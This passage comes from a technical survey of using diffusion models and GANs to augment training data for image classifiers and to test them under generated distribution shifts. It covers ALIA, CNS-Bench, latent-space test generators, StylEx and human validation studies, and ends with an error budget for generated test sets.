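The second filter uses a classifier trained on the original images. For each class k, let t_k be the average probability it gives to k on the training images of that class. ALIA discards an edited image if the classifier's top prediction is k with a probability of at least t_k. The edit has probably changed too little to be useful if k is the original label, and has probably changed the class if k is a different label.

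That second inference has the same weakness as the label-preserving search of Yang and colleagues, since the classifier may rely on its own shortcuts. On the biased Waterbirds set, the filter could discard a waterbird edited into a forest, which is the kind of image that would correct the shortcut.

Dunlap and colleagues measured what the automatic prompts and the filters contribute.

| Dataset | Hand-written prompt | ALIA's prompts | ALIA's prompts and filters |
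|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 79.9% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| CUB | 71.0% | 71.3% | 72.7% |
| Waterbirds | 63.6% | 70.2% | 71.4% |

The prompts mattered most on Waterbirds. Filtering added 1.2 to 2.3 points, but on iWildCam and Waterbirds this was about as large as the spread between training runs. On iWildCam, the editing tool mattered more than the prompts or filtering, and InstructPix2Pix reached only 76.2%. It often made the pictures look airbrushed or erased most of their content.

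Later methods try to prevent failures as well as filter them out. *Data Augmentation for Image Classification Using Generative AI* (2025) cuts out the object with a segmentation model and varies the background, as Yadav and colleagues later did. *Contrastive Visual Data Augmentation* (2025) asks a multimodal model which other class the target most resembles and which visible features distinguish them. It prompts the generator for those features, then has the multimodal model check that they appear in the images.

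ALIA also does not use the classifier's weaknesses to choose its prompts. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) adds this feedback from the classifier and refines the prompts based on the images they produce. It reports higher accuracy than ALIA with fewer images.

### Newer methods under equal conditions

Papers on prompt-driven augmentation use different generators, classifiers and datasets, which makes their gains hard to compare. Li, Shi and colleagues therefore reimplemented seven methods with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and generated five images for every real one. Four of the methods show the main differences:

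- Real Guidance edits each photograph with SDEdit and a prompt that names its class.
- GIF also adjusts the starting noise, so that images keep their class but differ from the original, and it varies the style named in the prompt.
- DiffuseMix applies style instructions, then joins part of the edited image to part of the original.
- Diff-Mix fine-tunes the generator, then edits a photograph of one class with a prompt for another, which puts a new object on the old background.

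For a test of distribution shift, they trained classifiers on 20 photographs per class from DomainNet and tested them on other styles.

| Method | Photographs | Clipart | Paintings | Sketches | Quick drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 24.5% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Real Guidance | 42.1% | 22.4% | 17.0% | 11.4% | 3.2% |
| GIF | 46.8% | 26.8% | 22.3% | 18.5% | 5.1% |
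| DiffuseMix | 32.4% | 10.5% | 10.7% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| Diff-Mix | 49.7% | 31.6% | 24.7% | 24.9% | 5.0% |

Part of the gain comes from having more images, since accuracy on photographs doubled too. But with Diff-Mix, accuracy on sketches rose from a tenth of the accuracy on photographs to half, so the generated images also helped with the shift. The prompts had the form "a <domain-name> image of a <class-name>", which suggests that the generator received the names of the test styles. Quick drawings improved least, probably because Stable Diffusion rarely produces such crude outlines.

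The same methods lower accuracy when the label depends on details that the generator has not learned. On Semi-iNat, which has 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, all four methods tested lowered accuracy, from 41.9% to between 32.9% and 39.0%. When Li, Shi and colleagues grouped the species into 123 broader orders, Diff-Mix raised accuracy by half a percentage point. Accuracy tended to rise for insects and fungi that stand out from their background and to fall for plants. Diff-Mix also lowered accuracy on blood cells, from 60.0% to 58.0% with five training images per class, while the gentle edits made by Real Guidance raised it to 70.7%.

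*Improving Diffusion-Based Augmentation for Data-Scarce Image Classification* (Oh, Koh and Jeong, 2026) traces such failures to fine-tuning on very few images, which makes the generator get small details wrong and repeat the same composition regardless of the prompt. The paper's method changes two steps of generation without retraining the model. Before denoising, it adjusts the starting noise so that the model's first estimate of each image moves away from its estimates for the plain prompt used in fine-tuning. Later, it finds the object with a segmentation model and blends in features from a real photograph only inside the object's outline.

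They report accuracy gains of up to 2.94 points on a version of CUB in which the rarest species each have only one training photograph. Ordinary training on this version reaches 33.7% with a ResNet-50 and 53.9% with a vision transformer. The method also improved accuracy when they trained classifiers on five photographs per species and tested them on Waterbirds.

Some methods train classifiers only on generated images. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) does this and beats training on real images by up to 15% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, two test sets of artworks, drawings and other non-photographic images. The generator's broader training data probably explain much of this advantage, as with Hemati and colleagues' results on PACS.

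### How many generated images to use

A small share of generated images leaves a spurious correlation largely in place, as in Mao and colleagues' experiments. In the Waterbirds test, ALIA added 839 edited images to 1,139 originals. If half the edits put the bird on the opposite background, the share of birds on their usual background would fall only from 100% to 79%. At the same rate, five generated images for every real one would lower it to 58%.

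More generated images also bring more errors. On CUB, ALIA's benefit peaked at 1,000 added images, a fifth of the training set, and then shrank. Images generated from text alone lowered accuracy almost from the start, and with 2,000 of them the classifier was less accurate than with none. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the classifier adapts to the look of these text-generated images, which differ more from the original photographs than edited images do.

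The best way to mix real and generated images also depends on whether the classifier was pretrained. Li, Shi and colleagues compared adding all the generated images to the real ones, randomly replacing real images with generated ones during training, and using generated images alone. The table shows accuracy for GIF on Caltech-101, with a classifier trained from scratch, and for Diff-II on birds, with a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Diff-II generates images by blending the latent codes of two photographs of the same class.

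| Training images | Caltech-101, from scratch | Birds, pretrained, ten per species |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 50.0% | 69.9% |
| Real and all generated | 76.1% | 71.1% |
| Real, with random replacement | 56.4% | 73.0% |
| Generated only | 51.4% | 44.7% |

Adding all the generated images makes the training set six times as large, so the gain on Caltech-101 may partly come from longer training. A pretrained classifier needs less training, and wrong details in the images can lower its accuracy more.

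Generating more images can't make up for missing coverage. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) analyses the case in which generated images always have correct labels. Suppose no kind of image is more than C times as common in reality as among the generated images. A classifier's excess error (its error beyond that of the best possible classifier) is then at most C times as high on real images as on generated ones. If snow appears in 10% of real images and 1% of generated ones, C is at least 10, so a classifier with an excess error of 0.5% on generated images could have 5% on real ones. If the generator never produces snow, no finite C exists, and even unlimited generated data provide no information about snow unless the classifier and the true labels change smoothly from one image to the next.

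Odunlami and colleagues also built a classifier to show how large the gap can get. Its error was up to 0.5% on generated counterparts of ImageNet images and 99.25% on the real images. Ordinary training didn't produce such a large gap, and networks with lower errors on generated images tended to have lower errors on real ones. But the example shows that testing on generated images can't replace testing on photographs, even when accuracy on the generated images is high.

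### Retrieved photographs and larger pretraining

All of Stable Diffusion's information about aircraft comes from its training data, so a developer could instead search those data for photographs of aircraft and train a classifier on them directly. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compares images generated with Stable Diffusion v1.5 to images retrieved from its training dataset, LAION-2B, by searching for class names in captions or for similar CLIP features. For both sources, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues kept the 30% of images per class that best matched the class name according to CLIP.

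They used the images to fine-tune a CLIP model already trained on LAION-2B. The table gives results for identifying aircraft models, the task where generated images helped most. To measure accuracy, they trained a linear classifier on the CLIP model's features, using the benchmark's labelled photographs.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
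| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
| 500,000 generated | About 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved | About 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

Retrieved images matched or beat an equal number of generated ones on all five tasks (ImageNet, textures, cars, flowers and aircraft). Training on generated images sometimes lowered CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. Adding them to the full set of retrieved aircraft images also lowered accuracy, so they added nothing useful that the retrieved images lacked.

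To find the cause, Geng and colleagues passed the retrieved photographs through SDEdit at different strengths. This adds the generator's blurs and artefacts but, at moderate strength, preserves details such as the number of engines. Any amount of this processing lowered accuracy on aircraft, but photographs processed at strength 0.5 still gave much better results than fully generated images, so wrong details and unrealistic compositions account for part of the gap. For example, generated pictures of an Airbus A320 often had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels.

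Geng and colleagues support their comparison with the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. The theorem applies only loosely here, because a language model wrote the prompts and Stable Diffusion's text encoder learned from other data. They also measured accuracy on standard test sets and left robustness for later work. Their results make retrieval a necessary baseline, but don't show that it handles distribution shift better than generation does.

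Generation has clearer advantages over retrieval in some cases. Retrieval is impossible when the generator's training data are private, and it finds few images when the combination is rare. Geng and colleagues suggest generating those missing combinations. They also cite a medical study in which images from a Stable Diffusion model adapted to real medical images outperformed medical images retrieved from LAION. An image-editing model can also show the same bird on two backgrounds. Methods that compare predictions across backgrounds need such pairs, and a search will almost never find them.

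*Retrieval-enriched zero-shot image classification in low-resource domains* (2024) gives another reason to retrieve images rather than generate them. In its examples from specialised domains, generated images either barely differ from the originals or break the rules of the domain. The advantage of *Deliberate Practice* on drawings doesn't answer Geng and colleagues' argument either, because it was measured against classifiers trained on ImageNet rather than on retrieved drawings.

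Pretraining on a larger dataset is also an alternative to generating images. In experiments by Li, Shi and colleagues, a classifier trained from scratch on the full set of bird photographs reached 39.7% accuracy, or 66.8% with generated images added. A classifier pretrained on ImageNet reached 69.9% with ten photographs per species and no generated images. Adding generated images improved the pretrained classifier by less than four points. A developer who can start from a strong pretrained network should therefore measure how much generated images improve that network, rather than one trained from scratch.

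### Classifying with the generative model itself

A generative model can also do the classifying. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label given the image. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the image given a label, and chooses the label with the highest p(x | y)p(y). Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, use a diffusion model that receives the class as an input. To classify an image, they do the following:

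1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Ask the model to predict the noise once for each possible class.
3. Repeat with other noise samples and average the squared errors.
4. Choose the class with the lowest average error.

If the model removes noise from a picture more accurately when given "waterbird" than when given "landbird", the prediction is "waterbird".

They expect this to reduce shortcuts because a generative model has to account for the whole picture, including the bird, and its loss does not approach zero as a classifier's does. An ordinary classifier that uses the background already labels most images correctly, so the loss on those images approaches zero and leaves little training signal for learning about the bird.

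They tested the idea on four image benchmarks and one benchmark of online comments. For the comments, they used a language model instead of a diffusion model. The table gives accuracy on images from the new hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the others. For FMoW, the groups are world regions and the test images come from a later period. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first classifier got wrong.

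| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Camelyon17 | FMoW | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 32.2% | 50.5% | 78.3% | 27.5% | 53.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9% | 42.1% | 65.8% | 31.8% | 55.6% |
| Class-balanced training | 31.6% | 68.9% | 78.3% | 26.1% | 58.1% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% | 90.8% | 35.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier is best in every column, though only by half a point on CelebA. On data like the training set, it also beats ERM on three of the five benchmarks, but on CivilComments it scores 79.8% to ERM's 90.6%.

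These baselines are low because Li, Kumar and Pathak trained every classifier from scratch and chose settings without any information about the shift. With pretrained networks, ERM usually reaches about 73% on Waterbirds, and the best methods that use group labels exceed 92%. The diffusion model, however, worked on images compressed by a pretrained encoder. When the researchers replaced this encoder with a simple one fitted to each dataset, its accuracy fell to 61.7% on Waterbirds but rose to 93.8% on Camelyon17. Pretraining therefore explains part of the Waterbirds result but not the model's overall advantage.

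Other checks support their explanation. Larger ordinary classifiers did no better on Waterbirds, so the diffusion model's greater size is probably not the cause. On CivilComments, they trained an ordinary classifier to model the text as well as predict the label. Its worst-group accuracy stayed at about 35%, compared with 61.4% for a generative classifier of the same size. This suggests that modelling the input helps only when it is done separately for each label.

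A simplified case shows when the approach should fail. Suppose a real feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with standard deviation σ, and a shortcut equals +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Linear discriminant analysis, a classic generative classifier, weights each feature by its class average divided by its variance within the class. The real feature gets a weight of 1/σ² and the shortcut gets 0.8/0.36 ≈ 2.2. The real feature's weight is 44 at σ = 0.15, twenty times the shortcut's, but only 2.8 at σ = 0.6, so the shortcut then matters almost as much. In simulations with many additional noisy features, Li, Kumar and Pathak found that the generative method beat logistic regression under distribution shift at σ = 0.15 but lost to it at σ = 0.6, both with and without the shift.

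The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation, which they call impractically high at present. Classifying each Waterbirds image takes 200 passes through a network of 395 million parameters, compared with one pass through a ResNet-50 of 26 million. With the 62 classes of FMoW, their procedure takes about 8,200 passes per image. It is also unclear how to combine these classifiers with augmentations such as mixup. Tests by Dünkel and colleagues on generated shifts were less favourable to a diffusion classifier.

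## Testing and validating classifiers on generated shifts

Developers can also use a generator to test a classifier rather than train it. Photographers rarely capture the same fox in clear weather, light snow and a blizzard, but a generator can produce all three pictures. If the pictures differ only in the amount of snow, any change in the classifier's answer comes from the snow.

The test takes N images with content codes cᵢ and labels yᵢ. It keeps each content code, changes only the nuisance code n, and records the accuracy

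A(n) = share of images for which f(g(cᵢ, n)) = yᵢ,

where f is the classifier and g the generator. A developer can also record the change in the classifier's output. If h(x) is its score for a chosen class, the average effect of changing the nuisance from n₀ to n₁ is

(1/N) Σᵢ [h(g(cᵢ, n₁)) − h(g(cᵢ, n₀))].

*Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) uses an average of this kind and describes it as an estimate of the average causal effect. This average is more sensitive than accuracy, which stays the same when the probability of the right class falls from 0.95 to 0.60. But opposite effects can cancel. If brighter light raises the "smiling" score by 2 for half the faces and lowers it by 2 for the rest, the average effect is zero even though the classifier responds to light. Averaging the absolute changes prevents this cancellation.

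### Weather and style at increasing strength

CNS-Bench, the benchmark by Dünkel and colleagues, applies this procedure to 100 ImageNet classes and 14 nuisances. Eight are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six are kinds of weather, such as snow, fog and sandstorm. They made the images as follows:

1. Learn a new text code for each class from ImageNet photographs, so that Stable Diffusion 2.0 draws the class more as ImageNet shows it. A ResNet-50 classified 74% of the resulting images correctly, compared with 68% when the prompt used the ordinary class name.
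2. Train a diffusion slider for every pair of class and nuisance, 1,400 in all, from prompts such as "fox" and "fox in heavy snow".
3. Generate 50 starting images per pair, each at six slider strengths from 0 to 2.5. The slider stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps.
4. Filter out images that no longer show the class, and keep a starting image only if all six versions pass.

This left 192,168 of 420,000 images. The slider's strength is only a rough measure of severity. Raising it by 0.5 made the nuisance more visible, as measured by CLIP, in 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the nuisance in 24% of images at strength 1 and 84% at strength 2.5, so the lower settings are a weak test of robustness.

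The filter matters most at high shift strengths. In a sample of snow and cartoon images, 98% still clearly showed their class at strength 1, but only 71% did at strength 2.5. The filter removes an image that fails two of four checks. Two checks use CLIP to compare the image with a description of the class, with and without the nuisance. The other two use CLIP and DINOv2 to compare the image with its unshifted version. Measured against human labels, the filter removed 88% of the images that had lost their class and 12% of those that still showed it. A simpler filter that checked only CLIP's match with the class name removed 90% of the images that had lost their class, but also 36% of those that still showed it. The images it wrongly removed tended to be hard to classify, so it made classifiers look more robust than they were.

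Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The table shows the accuracy of eight of them, averaged over all 14 nuisances. The last column compares each classifier's increase in error with that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, so lower values are better.

| Classifier | No shift | Strength 1.5 | Strength 2.5 | Increase in error relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (convolutional) | 89% | 85% | 73% | 0.790 |
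| ConvNeXt-B (newer convolutional) | 93% | 89% | 79% | 0.686 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 87% | 82% | 69% | 0.926 |
| DeiT3-B (transformer, newer training recipe) | 91% | 88% | 79% | 0.610 |
| VMamba-B (state-space model) | 91% | 89% | 80% | 0.574 |
| MAE ViT-B (pretrained to fill in hidden patches) | 92% | 88% | 78% | 0.732 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 87% | 86% | 82% | 0.228 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 92% | 91% | 86% | 0.349 |

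Classifier rankings change with the severity of the shift. CLIP ViT-L is six points behind ConvNeXt without a shift and three points ahead at the highest strength. Among the five architectures that Dünkel and colleagues compared directly, the plain ViT lost the least accuracy to a mild painting style but did worse than the others when the style was strong. For the cartoon style, the order stayed the same at every strength. Rankings also depend on the measure used. DeiT3 beats ConvNeXt in the last column, but ConvNeXt is ahead after a correction for accuracy on unshifted images.

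The ten classifiers with the smallest relative increase in error are all CLIP or DINOv2 networks. Their large pretraining sets probably help, but the filter also uses CLIP and DINOv2, so it may favour images that are easy for these networks to classify.

Dünkel and colleagues also conclude that self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, improves robustness more than supervised pretraining on a larger dataset, but their evidence is mixed. ViT-B pretrained on the larger labelled dataset had a relative error of 0.722, slightly better than the 0.732 for MAE, a self-supervised method. Two other self-supervised methods, MoCo v3 and DINO, did better, at 0.669 and 0.636, but the paper's appendix lists 0.676 for what appears to be the same DINO model.

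Gradual shifts also reveal each image's failure point, the lowest shift strength at which the classifier gets it wrong. Failures accumulate gradually as snow increases, whereas many cartoon images first fail at a strength of about 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may be choosing the ImageNet class "comic book". That answer is arguably not an error for a cartoon fox, so some of the measured drop in accuracy may come from an ambiguous label.

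On about 12,000 snow and cartoon images, the diffusion classifier's accuracy fell by 0.106 on average, compared with 0.07 for a supervised ViT and 0.05 for MAE, and the gap grew as the shifts became more severe. By contrast, generative classifiers did better than ordinary ones in Li, Kumar and Pathak's experiments, but most of those experiments involved spurious correlations. Resisting such shortcuts may not help when snow or a new style changes the whole picture.

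### Searching for failures

A sweep over snow or fog tests only the nuisances that the developer thought of. Software engineers have therefore built test generators that search a latent space for any image the classifier gets wrong. *SINVAD* (2020) searches the latent space of a VAE, so its test images look more plausible than images made by altering pixels directly. Unlike a formal certificate, a search that finds no failure doesn't prove there are none.

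Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same search with VAEs, GANs and diffusion models. It minimises

fitness(x) = p(expected class) − highest p of any other class,

where p is the classifier's probability. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give a fitness of 0.3, and a negative value means the classifier has chosen another class. The search is a genetic algorithm:

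1. Start from the code of a correctly classified image and make 25 variants by adding a little noise.
2. Generate the images and keep the ten codes with the lowest fitness.
3. Make new codes by joining part of one surviving code to part of another and adding noise.
4. Double the noise if the best fitness has not changed, and reset it otherwise.
5. Stop at the first misclassified image or after 250 rounds.

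Other programs look for the boundary between two classes, where the classifier is undecided. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, start from a StyleGAN image and take the classifier's second choice as the target. Their tool, Mimicry, generates an image of the target class and mixes the two codes layer by layer,

w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w₁,

with a separate weight κ for each layer. It looks for weights that bring |p₁ − p₂|/(p₁ + p₂) close to zero, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two classes. Mimicry generally got closer to the boundary than SINVAD, and the advantage was clearest on photographs. On ImageNet, 7% of its final images had drifted to a boundary that did not involve the original class, compared with 59% for SINVAD.

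Recent work refines this approach. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) reports that mixing latent codes finds more faults than randomly truncating them, and produces more valid and more varied images. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) replaces Mimicry's repeated refinement with a single step from each image towards an example of another class.

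None of these searches keeps the content code fixed, so they can change the digit itself. A classifier should be undecided about a digit halfway between a 5 and a 6, so an image that leaves it undecided is evidence of a fault only if people see a clear 5.

### Finding the attributes that flip a classifier

StylEx, a method by Lang and colleagues, can help explain what causes a classifier's failures by looking for single StyleGAN2 style numbers that change the classifier's output. An ordinary StyleGAN may not reproduce the details that the classifier uses. When Lang and colleagues trained one on retinal photographs, it generated only healthy eyes. StylEx therefore gives the generator the classifier's output as an extra input and penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for a photograph and for its reconstruction.

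The search for attributes then raises and lowers every style number in a set of images and computes the average effect on the class score. It selects the number with the largest effect, sets aside the images on which that change has a large enough effect, and repeats on the rest. The table shows how many of 1,000 images changed class after edits to at most ten attributes. The first column gives the results for an ordinary StyleGAN2 with the selection method from *StyleSpace Analysis*.

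| Classifier | Earlier selection method | StylEx search, ordinary generator | Full StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

For faces, nearly all the benefit comes from the search, but for leaves and retinas, where the signs of disease are small, the generator also has to learn from the classifier.

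Skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour affected the age classifier most. White hair is a reasonable sign of age, but glasses are a shortcut. StylEx doesn't separate the two kinds of attribute, and Lang and colleagues warn that a change in the classifier's output doesn't necessarily mean the true label has changed. A person has to decide which attributes are nuisances before treating a flipped prediction as a fault.

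Two groups tried to replicate the work, both in papers titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the model with the published weights and found the same four leading attributes for age. In their user study, people matched edits to the right attribute 97.8% of the time for age and 94% for gender, close to the original 98.3% and 96%. However, the age images came from the original project, so the age result mostly retested viewers' judgments rather than the method.

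Training a new model was harder, because Lang and colleagues had not released their training code. Van de Geijn and colleagues found training unstable even on small images of the digits 8 and 9. One model that converged was trained with a classifier that always predicted "8", so they could not use it to test whether involving the classifier helps. Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) trained models on three datasets at reduced resolution. Their results, including a 54-person study, support the original claims, although the images were poorer. Image quality also fell as more attributes changed, so a prediction that flips only after ten edits is weaker evidence than one that flips after a single edit.

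### Do people and real photographs confirm the failures?

A generated test is valid if each image still matches its label, people find each image plausible as an input for the task, and the measured drop in accuracy predicts the drop on real shifted photographs.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people check the labels and plausibility of generated images. They call an image valid if a person can confidently assign it to one of the task's classes, so an obviously edited picture of a dog can be valid. Two people judged each image, and the study did not count images on which they disagreed.

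A generated image can be valid and still have the wrong label. SINVAD produced 100 supposed failures from photographs of the house number 5. The assessors agreed on 74 of them and accepted 67 as house numbers, but only about six of those (9%) still showed a 5. On handwritten digits, all the SINVAD images they agreed on were valid and 58% kept their label, compared with 99% of the valid digits from a program that adds faint pixel noise.

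Riccio and Tonella tried two automatic checks that reject an image if a VAE reconstructs it badly. Both accepted all 100 of SINVAD's house numbers, including those whose digit had changed. The checks are meant to detect unusual images, and a 5 that has become a 1 is still an ordinary house number.

Maryam and colleagues repeated the exercise with 364 people. The table shows their results for the larger of two search steps.

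| Images and generator | Failures found | Confirmed as valid | Also kept the label | True failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
| Handwritten digits, diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers, GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| House numbers, diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
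| ImageNet pizza, GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |
| ImageNet pizza, diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

The share of true failures ranges from 4% to 86%, so the raw number of failures is a poor measure of a classifier. Diffusion models did better on photographs of objects and worse on digits, perhaps because Stable Diffusion's original training images included few small pictures of single digits.

Mimicry's images were usually recognisable but often ambiguous, as its design implies. People saw one of the task's classes in 97% of its handwritten digits and 71% of its ImageNet pictures, but they saw the original class in only 46% and 19%, respectively. Sweeping over a chosen nuisance factor can preserve the class much more reliably. People checked 300 filtered CNS-Bench images and found three that no longer showed their class.

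There is far less evidence that the drop in accuracy on generated images predicts the drop on real ones. Dünkel and colleagues compared the two using OOD-CV, a collection of photographs that includes objects in bad weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on its ordinary photographs, then tested it on its weather photographs and on generated ones. Accuracy on the generated images stayed at about 95% up to strength 1.5. It fell from strength 2 onwards, but remained above the accuracy on the real weather photographs, which was 70.3% for snow, 66.2% for rain and 62.5% for fog.

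The generated test therefore greatly overestimated accuracy on these photographs. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other differences in OOD-CV, such as image quality and partly hidden objects. They may well be right, but these problems often occur in bad weather in real use too. The comparison also includes only 24 photographs of fog, which gives a standard error of about ten points.

Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on equal shares of ImageNet photographs and CNS-Bench images raised its accuracy on the real artworks and drawings of ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 80.2% to 78.1%. The generated styles evidently have something in common with real ones. This indirectly supports CNS-Bench, but doesn't show that the benchmark ranks classifiers correctly.

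A better check would test many classifiers on both generated and real images. If three classifiers lost 2, 4 and 8 points of accuracy on generated snow and 10, 14 and 22 on real snow, the generated test would be useful for choosing between them, but not for estimating their accuracy on real snow.

### An error budget

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 generated images correctly. The standard error from the limited number of images is

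√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%. Using 4,000 images would halve the error.

Testing on more images does not reduce the error caused by wrong labels. Suppose 50 labels in a test set of 1,000 generated images are wrong, and the test reports 80% accuracy. If the classifier correctly recognises what all 50 images actually show, its true accuracy is 85%. The reported figure can also be up to 5 points too high if the classifier makes the same mistakes as the labels. With 100,000 images the standard error falls to 0.13 points, but if 5% of the labels are still wrong, the reported accuracy can still be off by up to 5 points.

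Wrong labels matter most when comparing a classifier's accuracy at different severities. If all the labels are correct for images without snow but 5% are wrong for images with heavy snow, the wrong labels may account for up to 5 points of the measured drop in accuracy. Comparisons between classifiers are safer, because the wrong labels affect all of them and part of the error cancels.

Filtering can also make a classifier's measured accuracy too high, by removing good images that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images still show their class and the classifier gets 720 of those right, an accuracy of 80%. A filter with the CNS-Bench filter's error rates would remove 108 of the 900 good images and keep 12 of the 100 bad ones. If the classifier gets all 108 removed images and the 12 remaining bad ones wrong, its measured accuracy is 720/804, or about 90%. This is an extreme case.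 For a ResNet-50, Dünkel and colleagues found similar drops in accuracy on filtered images and on images that people had checked.

The share of wrong labels among images from a worst-case search can far exceed this 5% limit, so these images are not useful for estimating how often a classifier fails. They are useful for finding individual faults, which a person can confirm.

The more images people check, the smaller the rate of wrong labels a developer can rule out. Three wrong labels in 300 images, as in CNS-Bench, are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If people find none in 300 randomly chosen images, the true rate is probably below 1%. The error that wrong labels could add to a test result is then slightly smaller than the standard error of a test with 1,000 images.
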